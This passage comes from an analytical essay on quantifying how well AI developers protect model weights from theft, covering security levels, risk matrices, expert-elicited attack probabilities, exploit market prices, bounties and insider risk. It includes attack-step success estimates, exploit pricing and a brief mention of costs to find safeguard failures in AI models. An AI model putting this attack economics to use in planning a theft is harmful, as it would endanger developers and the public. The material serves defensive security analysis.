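A system that loses its weights to 1% of operations and one that loses them to 10% can both "likely thwart" an attack in the ordinary sense of the words. After twenty operations, the first has probably kept its weights and the second has very probably lost them. On a scale with RAND's bands, all four rows of the table would score 1.

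A state could plausibly direct twenty operations at a single developer. RAND estimates that the most cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations per year, so twenty would take less than a fifth of one nation's annual capacity. To keep the risk that at least one of the twenty succeeds below 10%, the developer would have to hold each operation's chance of success to about 0.5%, which the definition of SL4 does not require.

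The assumption of independence makes a large difference, though. Suppose that "10% per operation" means that one system in ten has a flaw that every competent attacker will find, while the other nine have none. Then the risk is still 10% after twenty operations. If the operations are independent, it is 88%. Real systems are probably somewhere in between, and attackers who learn from their failures would push the figure up. To estimate its risk over a year, a developer therefore needs to know why attacks fail as well as how often, and neither a level nor a single probability contains that information.

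### How much of this applies to security levels

Talbot (2023) defends risk matrices in *Yet another article about risk matrices*. He accepts most of Cox's mathematics but argues that people read too much into it, since Cox concluded only that matrices "should be used with caution" and with careful explanations of the judgements behind them. According to Talbot, critics tend to test badly designed matrices in isolation, while competent analysts combine a matrix with threat assessments and other evidence. Under ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, an organisation allocates its money in a later evaluation step, not by the colours of the matrix. He adds that a matrix takes few resources and helps a group discuss its risks, which may be enough for a mundane decision.

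Some of this is convincing. Using a matrix to start a discussion does little harm if better evidence settles it, and experiments are needed to show whether people decide better with a matrix or with numbers. But bad design can't fully explain the faults of matrices, because the only three-by-three colouring that meets Cox's conditions still ranks some pairs of risks in the wrong order. Talbot's observation that many successful organisations use matrices is weak evidence, since they may have succeeded for other reasons. Both sides also have something to promote, as Talbot's article ends by recommending software for building matrices, and Krisper's research group was developing a quantitative tool of the kind he recommends.

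The matrix may also be repairable. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a coherent way to use matrices for weather warnings and a consistent way to evaluate the results. Forecasters can compare their warnings with the weather that follows, but developers have no comparable record of thefts to check a security rating against.

A better defence of security levels is that the five levels form a single scale rather than a matrix. Nobody multiplies frequency by severity, so Cox's theorem about coloured grids doesn't apply. The levels are also cumulative, so an SL4 system should have every control that an SL3 system has. If both developers have installed everything on their lists, the higher-rated system is unlikely to be the weaker one.

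That reply answers the objection about reversed rankings but not the one about range compression, which can occur on a single scale. It also holds only when the levels are used alone. A safety policy that ties security levels to model capabilities combines a scale of possible harm with a scale of protection, which produces a table with two ordinal axes. Suppose a developer can improve the security of only one of two models, the first extremely dangerous and fairly well protected, the second moderately dangerous and poorly protected. The better choice depends on how many times more harm the first could do and how many times more likely the second is to be stolen, and the models' ranks on the two scales don't give either ratio.

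## Protection stated as an estimated probability of theft

A developer can only compare two models' chances of theft if someone estimates those chances. Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen argued in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016) that experts should estimate such probabilities directly. An expert who can rate a risk "high" already has some belief about how often the event happens, and can state it as a probability with a range around it. Krisper, who draws on Hubbard's work, also recommends replacing risk matrices with such estimates.

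Some reviewers want AI developers to quantify their protection against theft too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Anthropic for setting no quantitative threshold for its security measures. Anthropic's policy said only that the company would check whether it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a common method of this kind, splits the estimate into parts:

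expected loss per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

In FAIR, the middle term is vulnerability, the chance that the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defence. For an attacker with a fixed budget and duration, vulnerability is the P(b, t) that underlies the security levels. An analyst who expects two operations a year, each with a $1 million budget and a 3% chance of success, expects 0.06 thefts a year, or about one every 17 years.

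### From attack steps to a distribution

Few people can say offhand how likely a million-dollar operation is to succeed, so analysts break the attack into steps they know more about. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. None of the nine is a theft of model weights, but one has most of the same steps. In that attack, a criminal gang of class OC3 breaks into a small or medium-sized company, copies its data, and encrypts the files to demand a ransom.

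The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. For each step, the researchers used published statistics and judgement to choose a most likely value and a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. Each value assumes that the attacker has completed the previous steps and has no useful help from AI.

| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
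| Break in through an exposed application | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run the attacker's own code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep a channel open to the outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

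The most likely values multiply to 6.4%. A thief who only wanted the data could skip the last step and would succeed 8% of the time.

The single figure leaves out a lot of uncertainty. Multiplying all the low values gives 0.1%, and multiplying all the high ones gives 43%. Both are too extreme, since every step would have to be at the same end of its range at once. Analysts therefore use a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each step from a distribution fitted to its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. By a rough calculation, if the draws are independent, 90% of the results for this attack would fall between about 1% and 14%. Most of that spread comes from the first three steps, so better evidence about those would narrow the estimate most.

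Drawing the value for each step independently can make the estimate look too certain. An expert who overrates attackers at one step probably overrates them at the next, and those errors multiply instead of cancelling out. When Murray and colleagues combined several experts' answers, they picked one expert at random for each run and used only that expert's values.

Analysts often report the result as a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. A company can compare the curve with the losses it is willing to risk. For model weights, where the theft itself is the main loss, the nearest equivalent is the probability curve with a band of uncertainty around it.

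A chain like this also covers only one route to theft, and many of RAND's 38 attack methods could serve as alternatives. An analyst who leaves out a route will underestimate the risk, even if experts carefully judge the steps of the others.

### Training and scoring the experts

The simulation is only as accurate as the ranges that go into it. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. Untrained people tend to make their ranges much too narrow.

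In a typical training exercise, people estimate twenty quantities that the trainer can look up, such as the length of a river, by giving a range they are 90% sure contains each one. About 18 of the ranges should contain the right answer, but most people get far fewer on their first try and widen their ranges in the next round after seeing their results. Trainers also offer an imaginary choice between winning a prize if the true value lies in the range and spinning a wheel that wins the same prize 90% of the time. Anyone who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it.

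For forecasts of single events, a common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't affect the first part, and the second is zero only when q = p, so an honest forecast gives the best expected score. But the penalty for a mistake about a rare event is small. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is 5% scores worse by an average of only 0.0016 per question, so it takes many questions to detect even a fivefold error.

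Krisper notes that Hubbard and his co-authors recommend regular and immediate feedback as a check on risk assessments. Security experts can get such feedback within minutes when they answer practice questions about rivers. This practice can make them less overconfident in general, but it gives them no information about how often an intelligence agency gets past a particular defence.

Murray and colleagues had no correct answers to score their experts against, so they used the weaker test of whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average. Arguably they should, because disagreement with the group is a reason to be less sure. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts evidently took the disagreement into account much more than others. The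 researchers point out that the whole group could still have been far from the truth.

### Defences that fail together

Multiplying the chances of failure is also risky when several defences share a weakness. A system with five layers, each of which lets 20% of attacks through, seems extremely safe if the layers fail independently:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

But there may be a 5% chance that a single fault defeats all five layers, such as an administrator's account that controls every one of them, or a tampered update from a supplier they have in common. The total is then

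0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.0503, or about 5%

That is more than 150 times the first answer. Three more layers would bring the system to the eight that RAND lists for SL5, but if the same fault defeated those too, the risk would still be 5%. Halving the chance of the shared fault would cut the risk almost in half, so the developer gains more from looking for weaknesses the layers share than from adding layers. The developer also needs a good estimate of the shared fault's probability, and testing the layers one at a time can't provide it.

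In principle, analysts can handle this by estimating the chance that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have already failed. The more layers an attacker has passed, the more likely it is that a shared fault is responsible. In this example, the correct estimates for the five layers are 24%, 37%, 65%, 89% and 98%, which multiply to 5%. An expert who has tested the fifth layer alone and found that it stops four attacks in five would therefore need to give a 98% chance that it fails against an attacker who has passed the other four. Few people would reach that estimate by intuition.

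Murray and colleagues asked their experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. This is enough if the experts remember that an attacker at step five must have completed all four earlier steps. If they consider only the step just before, each answer after the first would be 37%, and the overall estimate would be 0.4%, less than a tenth of the true risk.

### How far the experts disagreed

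The human panel worked only on the ransomware attack. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how much AI would help the gang, given the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model could solve in a cybersecurity benchmark (a standard set of test problems). Each expert had to give 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty, then discuss them with the others and revise them. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two.

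The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success at each step. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. Some experts also seemed to struggle with the task. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

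An earlier pilot shows how much an estimate can depend on which experts are consulted. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports experts' estimates for a single step, a criminal gang developing and deploying malware against a large company. The starting probability without AI was 25%. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks in the benchmark.

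The experts worked in two groups with the same information. For the second-hardest task, three members of one group first answered 40%, 55% and 60%, then 55%, 60% and 60% after discussion. Two members of the other group began at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. Estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the two averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. The first group thought that a model able to solve such problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that solving isolated puzzles was weak evidence of how much a model would help with the messy work of a real attack. The estimates did not settle this disagreement. The organisers concluded that more puzzles of the same kind would not help, and recommended experiments that directly measure how much AI helps people carry out such tasks.

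These panels are small, and the pilot's organisers excluded two of its seven complete sets of answers because the experts had misread the question. For the other eight attacks in the larger study, the researchers used an AI model that played five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware attack, where they could compare the model with the human panel, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the model's in some cases.

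One of those eight was espionage by an OC5 attacker, which is probably the closest of the nine to state theft of weights. In the model, such espionage does less harm with the AI systems of 2025 than without them. The researchers say this is partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled spies, and partly because those experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates had. The researchers advise against using any of the study's exact figures for decisions.

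### Published odds of weight theft

People have assigned probabilities to weight theft, though mostly in informal settings. In one online discussion of AI developers' security, a participant defined "state-proof" as an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years, and said SL5 roughly corresponds to this. On that reading, the ε that RAND left unspecified would be 10–20%.

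Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody would get 80% protection for two years against one of the Chinese state's top three priorities, even with RAND's measures. The first participant explained that "top three" meant the three most prioritised cyberattacks of the year, in line with RAND's definition of OC5. The second agreed that this was a somewhat weaker attacker, but still thought it unreasonable to expect a file in use to stay safe for two years and doubted that any company would accept the isolation required.

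Part of their disagreement was therefore about the attacker, which was clear only because the claim specified an attacker, a period and a probability. The definition is still ambiguous, because 80–90% could be the chance of stopping a single operation. In that case, if all three of the year's top operations independently target the same weights, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27–49%.

Forecasting platforms offer little more. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 people forecast whether a leak or hack would make the weights of Meta's OPT-175B public by the start of 2023. They put the chance at 1%, and it did not happen. Their Brier score was 0.0001, but a forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025, which is also nearly perfect, so the outcome barely helps to decide which forecast was better.

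In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance that someone will confirm before 2027 that the swarm took any OpenAI weights. The chance that a theft took place is higher, since a theft might not be confirmed by then. If half of such thefts would be confirmed in time, 7% would imply a 14% chance that one took place. The play-money market *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* has the same limitation, since it covers only public attribution before 2030. It stood at 50%, but with so little money staked that the price is hardly evidence.

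### A security forecast that people can check

Computer security does have a probability forecast with a good record. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given published software flaw. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days (GitHub, 2024). The developers use machine learning to derive the importance of each factor from recorded attacks, rather than choosing it by judgement, according to *EPSS: Effort vs Coverage* by Empirical Security, the company that produces the scores.

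Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares EPSS with the common rule of fixing every flaw that has a CVSS severity score of 7 or more. That rule selected 50.7% of about 239,000 flaws, or roughly 121,000. These included 74.6% of the flaws that attackers exploited in the following 30 days, but attackers exploited only about 6% of the flaws selected. With EPSS, an organisation could cover about the same share of exploited flaws by fixing 6% of all flaws, or roughly 14,000, of which attackers exploited 47%.

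Version 5 followed in June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, an announcement by the developer, Empirical Security, reports that it scored 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The score measures how well the system ranks flaws, not whether its probabilities are accurate, so halving every probability would leave the score unchanged. The announcement says that calibration also improved but gives no figure.

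Anyone with the attack data could check the calibration of EPSS, because attackers exploit around 12,000 different flaws a month. If EPSS gave 10,000 flaws a 5% chance each, attackers should exploit about 500 of them within 30 days. If the flaws were roughly independent, a count below 450 or above 550 would be strong evidence that the forecasts were miscalibrated. The developers noticed that version 3 had become slightly less accurate over two years. An estimate of weight theft could go out of date in the same way without anyone noticing.

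EPSS doesn't directly give the probability that a company's model weights will be stolen. It forecasts whether attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere, not whether they will use it against a particular company. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all flaws known to have been exploited never turned up in more than one in 5,000 organisations. EPSS also covers only published flaws, but a state may attack through one that nobody else has found.

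A developer that made one forecast a year about theft of its own weights would learn very slowly how accurate its forecasts were. If the true risk were 1% a year, the developer would have an 82% chance of going twenty years without a theft. If the risk were 5%, the chance would still be 36%. Twenty years without a theft would therefore favour the lower figure by little more than two to one, even if the risk stayed constant while attackers adapted. Ten developers could collect the same amount of evidence in two years, but only if they faced similar attackers, their risks were independent, and they detected and disclosed every theft.

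## Protection stated as the attacker's cost

An AI developer may never see enough thefts to check an estimate of the yearly probability of theft, but it can study what an attack would cost before any theft happens. Attackers hire people, rent computers and buy tools, and some of these have market prices. A developer that knew a theft would cost the attacker at least $20 million could also compare that figure with the budgets in RAND's attacker classes.

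### Bits of security

The measure works best in cryptography. A cipher offers n bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2ⁿ operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. For a good cipher with a 128-bit key, no known attack is much faster than trying all 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) keys. Some keys offer far fewer bits of security than their length. A 2,048-bit key for RSA, a widely used encryption method, offers only about 112 bits because an attacker can break it by factoring a large number, which takes far fewer steps than trying every key.

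Operations convert easily into money. Suppose that a dollar buys 10¹⁵ guesses. An attacker with a budget of b dollars then finds an n-bit key with probability

P(b) = b × 10¹⁵ ÷ 2ⁿ

up to a maximum of 1. Against an 80-bit key, $1 million gives the attacker a 0.08% chance and $1 billion an 83% chance. Against a 128-bit key, even $1 billion gives a chance of only about 3 in 10¹⁵. A cryptographer can therefore draw the entire probability curve without waiting for a single theft.

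This is possible because the attack is precisely defined (the attacker has the encrypted file and needs the key) and the work comes in units that anyone can count and price. Ciphers are comparable enough that NIST sorts those meant to resist quantum computers into categories by strength. Still, the figure refers to the best *known* attack, and a mathematician could find a better one at any time. It also covers only one route, since a thief who copies the key from an administrator's computer doesn't need to perform the 2¹²⁸ operations.

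### Work factors for whole systems

Older texts call the attacker's cost the work factor. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle, taken from physical security, of comparing the cost of getting around a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. The work factor also depends on the attacker's tools. Someone who types one password every ten seconds needs up to 53 days to try them all, while a computer that tries a million per second needs less than half a second.

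Saltzer and Schroeder thought that the principle applied only imperfectly to computers. If a program checks permissions correctly, an attacker can't get it to open a file to the wrong person by trying repeatedly. The attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a mistake in the program, and Saltzer and Schroeder considered it very difficult to estimate reliably how long that would take. Unlike the number of possible cryptographic keys, the number of undiscovered mistakes in a program is unknown. One attacker may find a mistake in an afternoon while another searches for years without success.

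If nobody can calculate how much work an attack would take, a developer can hire attackers and measure it. Schudel and Wood proposed this approach in a paper on "adversary work factor" for DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to a Bellevue University page on security management, they hypothesised that the attacker's work is "a quantifiable metric" that gives insight into the relative strengths and weaknesses of complex systems.

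A test can show that a defence raises the attacker's cost more reliably than it can show what that cost is. Suppose a red team (people engaged to attack a system to test it) needs 200 hours to reach a protected file, and 500 hours after the owner adds a defence. At $150 an hour, the cost rises from $30,000 to $75,000. This is good evidence that the defence helps, provided the team was equally skilled both times and didn't learn from its first attempt. The evidence for the $75,000 figure is much weaker, because another team might know a trick that takes a day. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, scores the attacker's effort in points rather than dollars.

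### Rewards that bound the cost

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined the "cost to break" a system as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it. He proposed that companies measure it by offering rewards, since a market might find the team that knows how to break the system.

A successful claim puts an upper bound on the cost to break. If a tester hands over a working exploit (a method or program that takes advantage of a flaw) for $50,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $50,000. Establishing a lower bound takes longer. The maker offers $50,000 for every new flaw, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than $50,000 would profit from reporting it, so once the reports stop, the maker can claim that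 the cost to break is at least $50,000. The maker can save money by starting with a small reward and raising it gradually. The tester who can find a flaw most cheaply can't wait too long for a higher reward, because someone else may claim it first.

Schechter wanted companies to use these bounds to compete. A company could buy an exploit for a rival's product and show that the rival's upper bound was below its own lower bound. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase but keep the flaw secret so that the rival couldn't repair it. Ozment (2004) also preferred the cost to break over a measure of a company's security effort, because such effort doesn't always produce results.

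The upper bound is the more reliable of the two. One successful claim proves that somebody could break the product at that price. If nobody claims a reward, the product may be secure, but it may also be that few people looked or that those who found a flaw had a better offer. A researcher who finds flaws for an intelligence agency is unlikely to report them for a public reward. Testers might also sell a flaw to several buyers at a low price. Schechter's answer was that any buyer could then resell it anonymously to the maker for the full reward, but this doesn't help if every buyer values the secret more than the reward.

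Rewards are also harder to use for model weights than for ordinary software, because outsiders can't install their own copy of a developer's internal network and attack it at home, as they can with a web browser. The developer could offer a reward for stealing a dummy file the size of its weights, but it would have to let strangers attack systems its staff use every day.

### What exploits sell for

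Companies now pay large rewards for security flaws, and criminals and governments buy them too. The most valuable are zero-days, flaws that the maker of the product doesn't yet know about. In 2006, the blog post *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* reported a price of $4,000 for an exploit against Windows. Twenty years later, many exploits cost far more.

*Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) reports Google's maximum reward for flaws in its cloud. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reports a payment to the security company XBOW. The contest prizes below come from *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The underground prices come from the security company Bi.Zone, published in *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (CNews, 2026).

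| Flaw or exploit | Price in 2026 | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Design flaw that gives full control in Google's cloud | $250,000 | Top reward on offer |
| Attack on the Chrome browser using three flaws | $250,000 | Reward paid |
| Attack on VMware ESXi, which runs many virtual machines on one server | $200,000 | Contest prize |
| Attack on Microsoft SharePoint using two flaws | $100,000 | Contest prize |
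| Zero-day exploits for corporate equipment, for running code remotely or for gaining higher privileges | $50,000 to over $100,000 | Underground price |
| Exploits for known flaws in web applications | $500 to $10,000 | Underground price |

None of these is the price of stealing model weights. An exploit for Chrome might give an attacker control of one employee's computer, but the attacker would still have to get from there to the weights and copy them out unnoticed. Most prizes are also much smaller than the largest ones. The contest paid close to $1.3 million for 47 zero-days, an average of about $28,000.

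Prices don't measure labour well either. XBOW built its Chrome exploit in six days with a public AI model, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Even if its team had cost $10,000 a day, the work would have cost $60,000, less than a quarter of the $250,000 reward. A buyer may also pay less than an exploit cost to develop. Bi.Zone says that underground sellers charge less if they can sell the same exploit to more people. Ten buyers who pay $10,000 each could finance an exploit that cost $80,000 to develop.

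Advertised prices are weaker evidence than completed sales. *Hackers are selling a critical Windows zero-day exploit for $220,000* (Kundu, 2026) describes a March 2026 advertisement for an exploit of a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in February. The exploit also worked only for attackers who already had access to the target computer. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that Bi.Zone looked for public descriptions of the flaws in zero-day advertisements from January to October 2026. Bi.Zone could search for a match for 70% of the advertisements, and 77% of those still had no public description by November. Many of these flaws may still be secret, but some sellers may have had nothing to sell.

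Brokers who supply governments seldom publish their deals, but one case became public. *Рынок 0-day уязвимостей*, an article on the Russian website miner-world.ru, reports that Peter Williams stole eight exploits developed for US intelligence and sold them for $1.3 million, about $162,500 each. The buyer was Operation Zero, a Russian broker that the United States has since placed under sanctions. Buyers of stolen exploits get the results of a state's research without paying for the research itself.

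### How long an exploit lasts

The price of an exploit also has to be weighed against how long it remains useful. In a 2017 study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND found that zero-day exploits and the flaws behind them had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, according to a copy of the key findings on the Infowarrior mailing list. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months and a quarter more than 9.5 years. The Intercept (2017) reported that flaws did not disappear sooner if they were more severe or in more widely available programs.

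Once researchers had found a suitable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a security conference talk (Ablon, 2017), reported that more than 70% of exploits took a month or less. These figures don't include the time spent finding the flaw, which can be a large part of the cost.

Most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000 at the time, and even rare ones, such as a complete attack on an iPhone, seldom reached $1 million. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) quotes the study as saying that buyers often set the price regardless of how long the work took. One research firm said it charged three to five times a well-known broker's published prices.

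A $100,000 exploit costs its owner about $14,500 a year if it lasts 6.9 years, and about $67,000 a year if someone fixes the flaw after 18 months. The buyer can't know in advance how long an exploit will last. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover and disclose only about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile within a year. If that rate stayed constant, a state would lose about a quarter of its stockpile this way in five years.

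These figures are nearly a decade old, and both lifetimes and development times may have changed. Lifetimes also vary by product. A separate RAND study found that flaws in companies' IT infrastructure lasted 1,115 days on average, longer than flaws in most other kinds of software. RAND took this as a sign that exploits for such software cost less to develop.

### When an attack pays

An attacker's cost is useful to a defender mainly in comparison with what the attacker hopes to gain. For an attacker who wants to make a profit, an attack pays if

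probability of success × value of the asset > cost of the attack

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing weights worth $500 million to it. The attempt is worth $50 million on average, which easily justifies spending $10 million. The developer could make the attack unprofitable by reducing its chance of success below 2% or by raising its cost above $50 million.

The value in this formula depends on the attacker. A criminal gang might struggle to find a buyer for the weights, while a rival company could save most of the cost of training its own model. If that saving is $200 million, roughly the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, a 5% chance of success is worth $10 million. A state that wants the model for military purposes may value it much more highly, or in a way that can't be expressed in dollars.

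Attackers also choose how much to spend, so a system may not have a single cost to break. The invented systems A and B from the beginning show this. Their chances of losing the weights were 2% and 18% against a $1 million operation, and 60% and 25% against a $10 million one. For a thief who values the weights at $50 million, the expected profits are:

| Operation | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
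| $1 million | $0 | $8 million |
| $10 million | $20 million | $2.5 million |

This thief would spend $10 million on A but only $1 million on B. Spending another $9 million on B would raise the chance of success by seven percentage points, which is worthwhile only for a thief who values the weights at more than about $129 million. A developer therefore needs the probability curve as well as the prices to predict what an attacker will spend.

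An early version of the rule, in Schechter's 2002 paper, was that a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 might be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. He added in a footnote that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), worked out what happens then. A thief uses one exploit on victim after victim until someone discovers the flaw and the makers repair it. If there is an unlimited supply of similar victims, the exploit is worth

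(sL − cF) ÷ d

where s is the chance that a theft succeeds, L the value of the loot, c the chance of conviction, F the punishment in dollars, and d the chance that each use exposes the flaw.

Suppose that s is 50%, L is $1 million, c is 1%, F is $5 million and d is 10%. Each theft brings an expected profit of $450,000, but the exploit is worth $4.5 million because the thief can use it ten times on average. If an exploit cost $2 million, a company that compared this with its own $1 million would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Doubling the chance of exposure to 20% would halve the exploit's value, even if the thief were no more likely to fail or go to prison. Schechter and Smith therefore recommend that victims share what they learn about attacks.

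There are only a few frontier AI developers, so the assumption of unlimited victims doesn't hold for the theft of model weights. With five victims, the exploit in this example would be worth about $1.8 million. But a thief may also be able to use the same exploit against banks, ministries and arms manufacturers.

In some models, deterrence has a threshold. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) studies a defender who chooses how quickly to find and repair flaws, and an attacker who adjusts its effort in response. Once the product of the discovery and repair rates is high enough, the attacker gives up, and raising either rate brings no further benefit. That conclusion depends on the attacker's motives. Schechter and Smith assume that thieves avoid attacks on which they expect to lose money, but they don't assume this of terrorists. A government may also accept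 a financial loss to get an AI model it considers vital.

### What one more target costs a state

RAND's point that states can cheaply reuse tools they have already built is also an objection to measuring security by attacker cost. An analyst might estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit that runs an attacker's code through Chrome, but a state that already has the exploit pays only the marginal cost of one more attack.

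If a state uses the $500,000 exploit on ten targets, it spends an average of $50,000 per target. The marginal cost of an eleventh could be lower, but it isn't zero because each use might expose the flaw. If each use has a 10% chance of exposing it and a replacement costs $500,000, each use costs the state $50,000 on average, plus its operators' time.

States also pay for much of their capability whether or not they attack a particular developer. RAND notes that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and cites estimates of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea's spending. This money pays for people and tools that can be used in many operations. But a team that spends a year on one AI developer can't spend that year on another target, and lists of exploit prices don't account for that lost time.

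The objection has less force for work that is useful against only one target. Schechter and Smith point out that few organisations combine their systems in the same way, so an attacker may be unable to spread the cost of finding weaknesses in a particular combination. An invented theft shows the difference between a newcomer and a state that has tools already:

| Item | Newcomer | State with existing tools |
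|---|---|---|
| Three exploits | $1.5 million | $150,000 |
| Attack tools and infrastructure | $4 million | $100,000 |
| Study of this developer's network | $1 million | $1 million |
| Operators' pay | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Total | $8 million | $2.75 million |

A developer that reported the $8 million would overstate its protection against the state almost threefold. If it redesigned its network so that studying it cost $10 million, the total would be $17 million, or $11.75 million for the state, and the state's proportional advantage would be much smaller. Spending on making a network unusual may therefore protect better against a state than spending on removing flaws from standard products. But few outsiders will have examined an unusual system for mistakes, so it may contain some that are cheap to find.

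### Insiders

An attacker may not need an exploit. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and placing an agent among job applicants, and its experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The price of an insider's help depends on loyalty, debts, grievances and fear of prison, which have little to do with software quality. Someone who believes in the cause might help for nothing, and some people would refuse any sum.

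The attacker will normally take the cheapest route that works. If a technical attack would cost $50 million but an engineer with access would copy the weights for $3 million, the cost of theft is about $3 million, and doubling the cost of the technical attack would not raise it. Requiring two people to approve every copy would help more, because the attacker would have to bribe both and either might report the offer. If each had an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that neither did would be 64%.

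Insiders are in one respect easier to analyse than outside thieves. According to Schechter and Smith, an insider typically commits a single crime against a single target, so the defender can directly compare the value of what is stolen with the insider's cost. That cost is hard to find out, because a developer can offer the public a reward for flaws but can hardly advertise for employees willing to sell the weights.

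### Which cost, and how uncertain

Cost can still be a useful measure despite the marginal-cost objection, but a developer that gives a dollar figure needs to explain what it includes. The developer could give one figure for an attacker who starts with nothing and another for a state that already has exploits and trained staff. It should also say whether the estimates cover bribery.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost of using AI agents for attack and defence, for example, explains what its dollar figures include. They cover payments for AI models and certain outside data services, but not computing infrastructure, storage or human analysts' time. When an agent reused stored results from a paid service, the researchers still counted the normal price, so that the reported cost wouldn't depend on what earlier runs had bought. For a state's stock of exploits, that would mean reporting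 the full $500,000. This method works for comparing two defences under the same conditions, but it shouldn't be used to predict whether a particular state can afford an attack.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) covers a related kind of protection, the safeguards that stop people from misusing AI models. It reports that finding a safeguard failure cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that no failures were found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

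A single figure also doesn't show how much the cost can vary. Schechter's cost to break is an *expected* cost, or average. Suppose a network has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that an attacker can find and exploit for $100,000, and that a theft otherwise costs $11.1 million. The expected cost is $10 million, but an attacker willing to spend only $100,000 has a 10% chance of success. If the weights are worth $500 million to that attacker, the $100,000 attempt is worth $50 million on average.

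A distribution avoids this problem. In this example, the developer could report that an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding with $100,000, and that the chance stays at 10% until the budget reaches $11.1 million, when success becomes certain. In general, the budget at which P(b, t) reaches 10% is the amount within which a tenth of attackers would succeed. The distribution of the attacker's cost is therefore the probability curve with its axes swapped, and a developer needs the same evidence for both. Market prices can supply some of that evidence, mostly for flaws in standard products. For its own network and staff, the developer would have to rely on tests and expert judgement.

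## Protection stated as the time an attack takes

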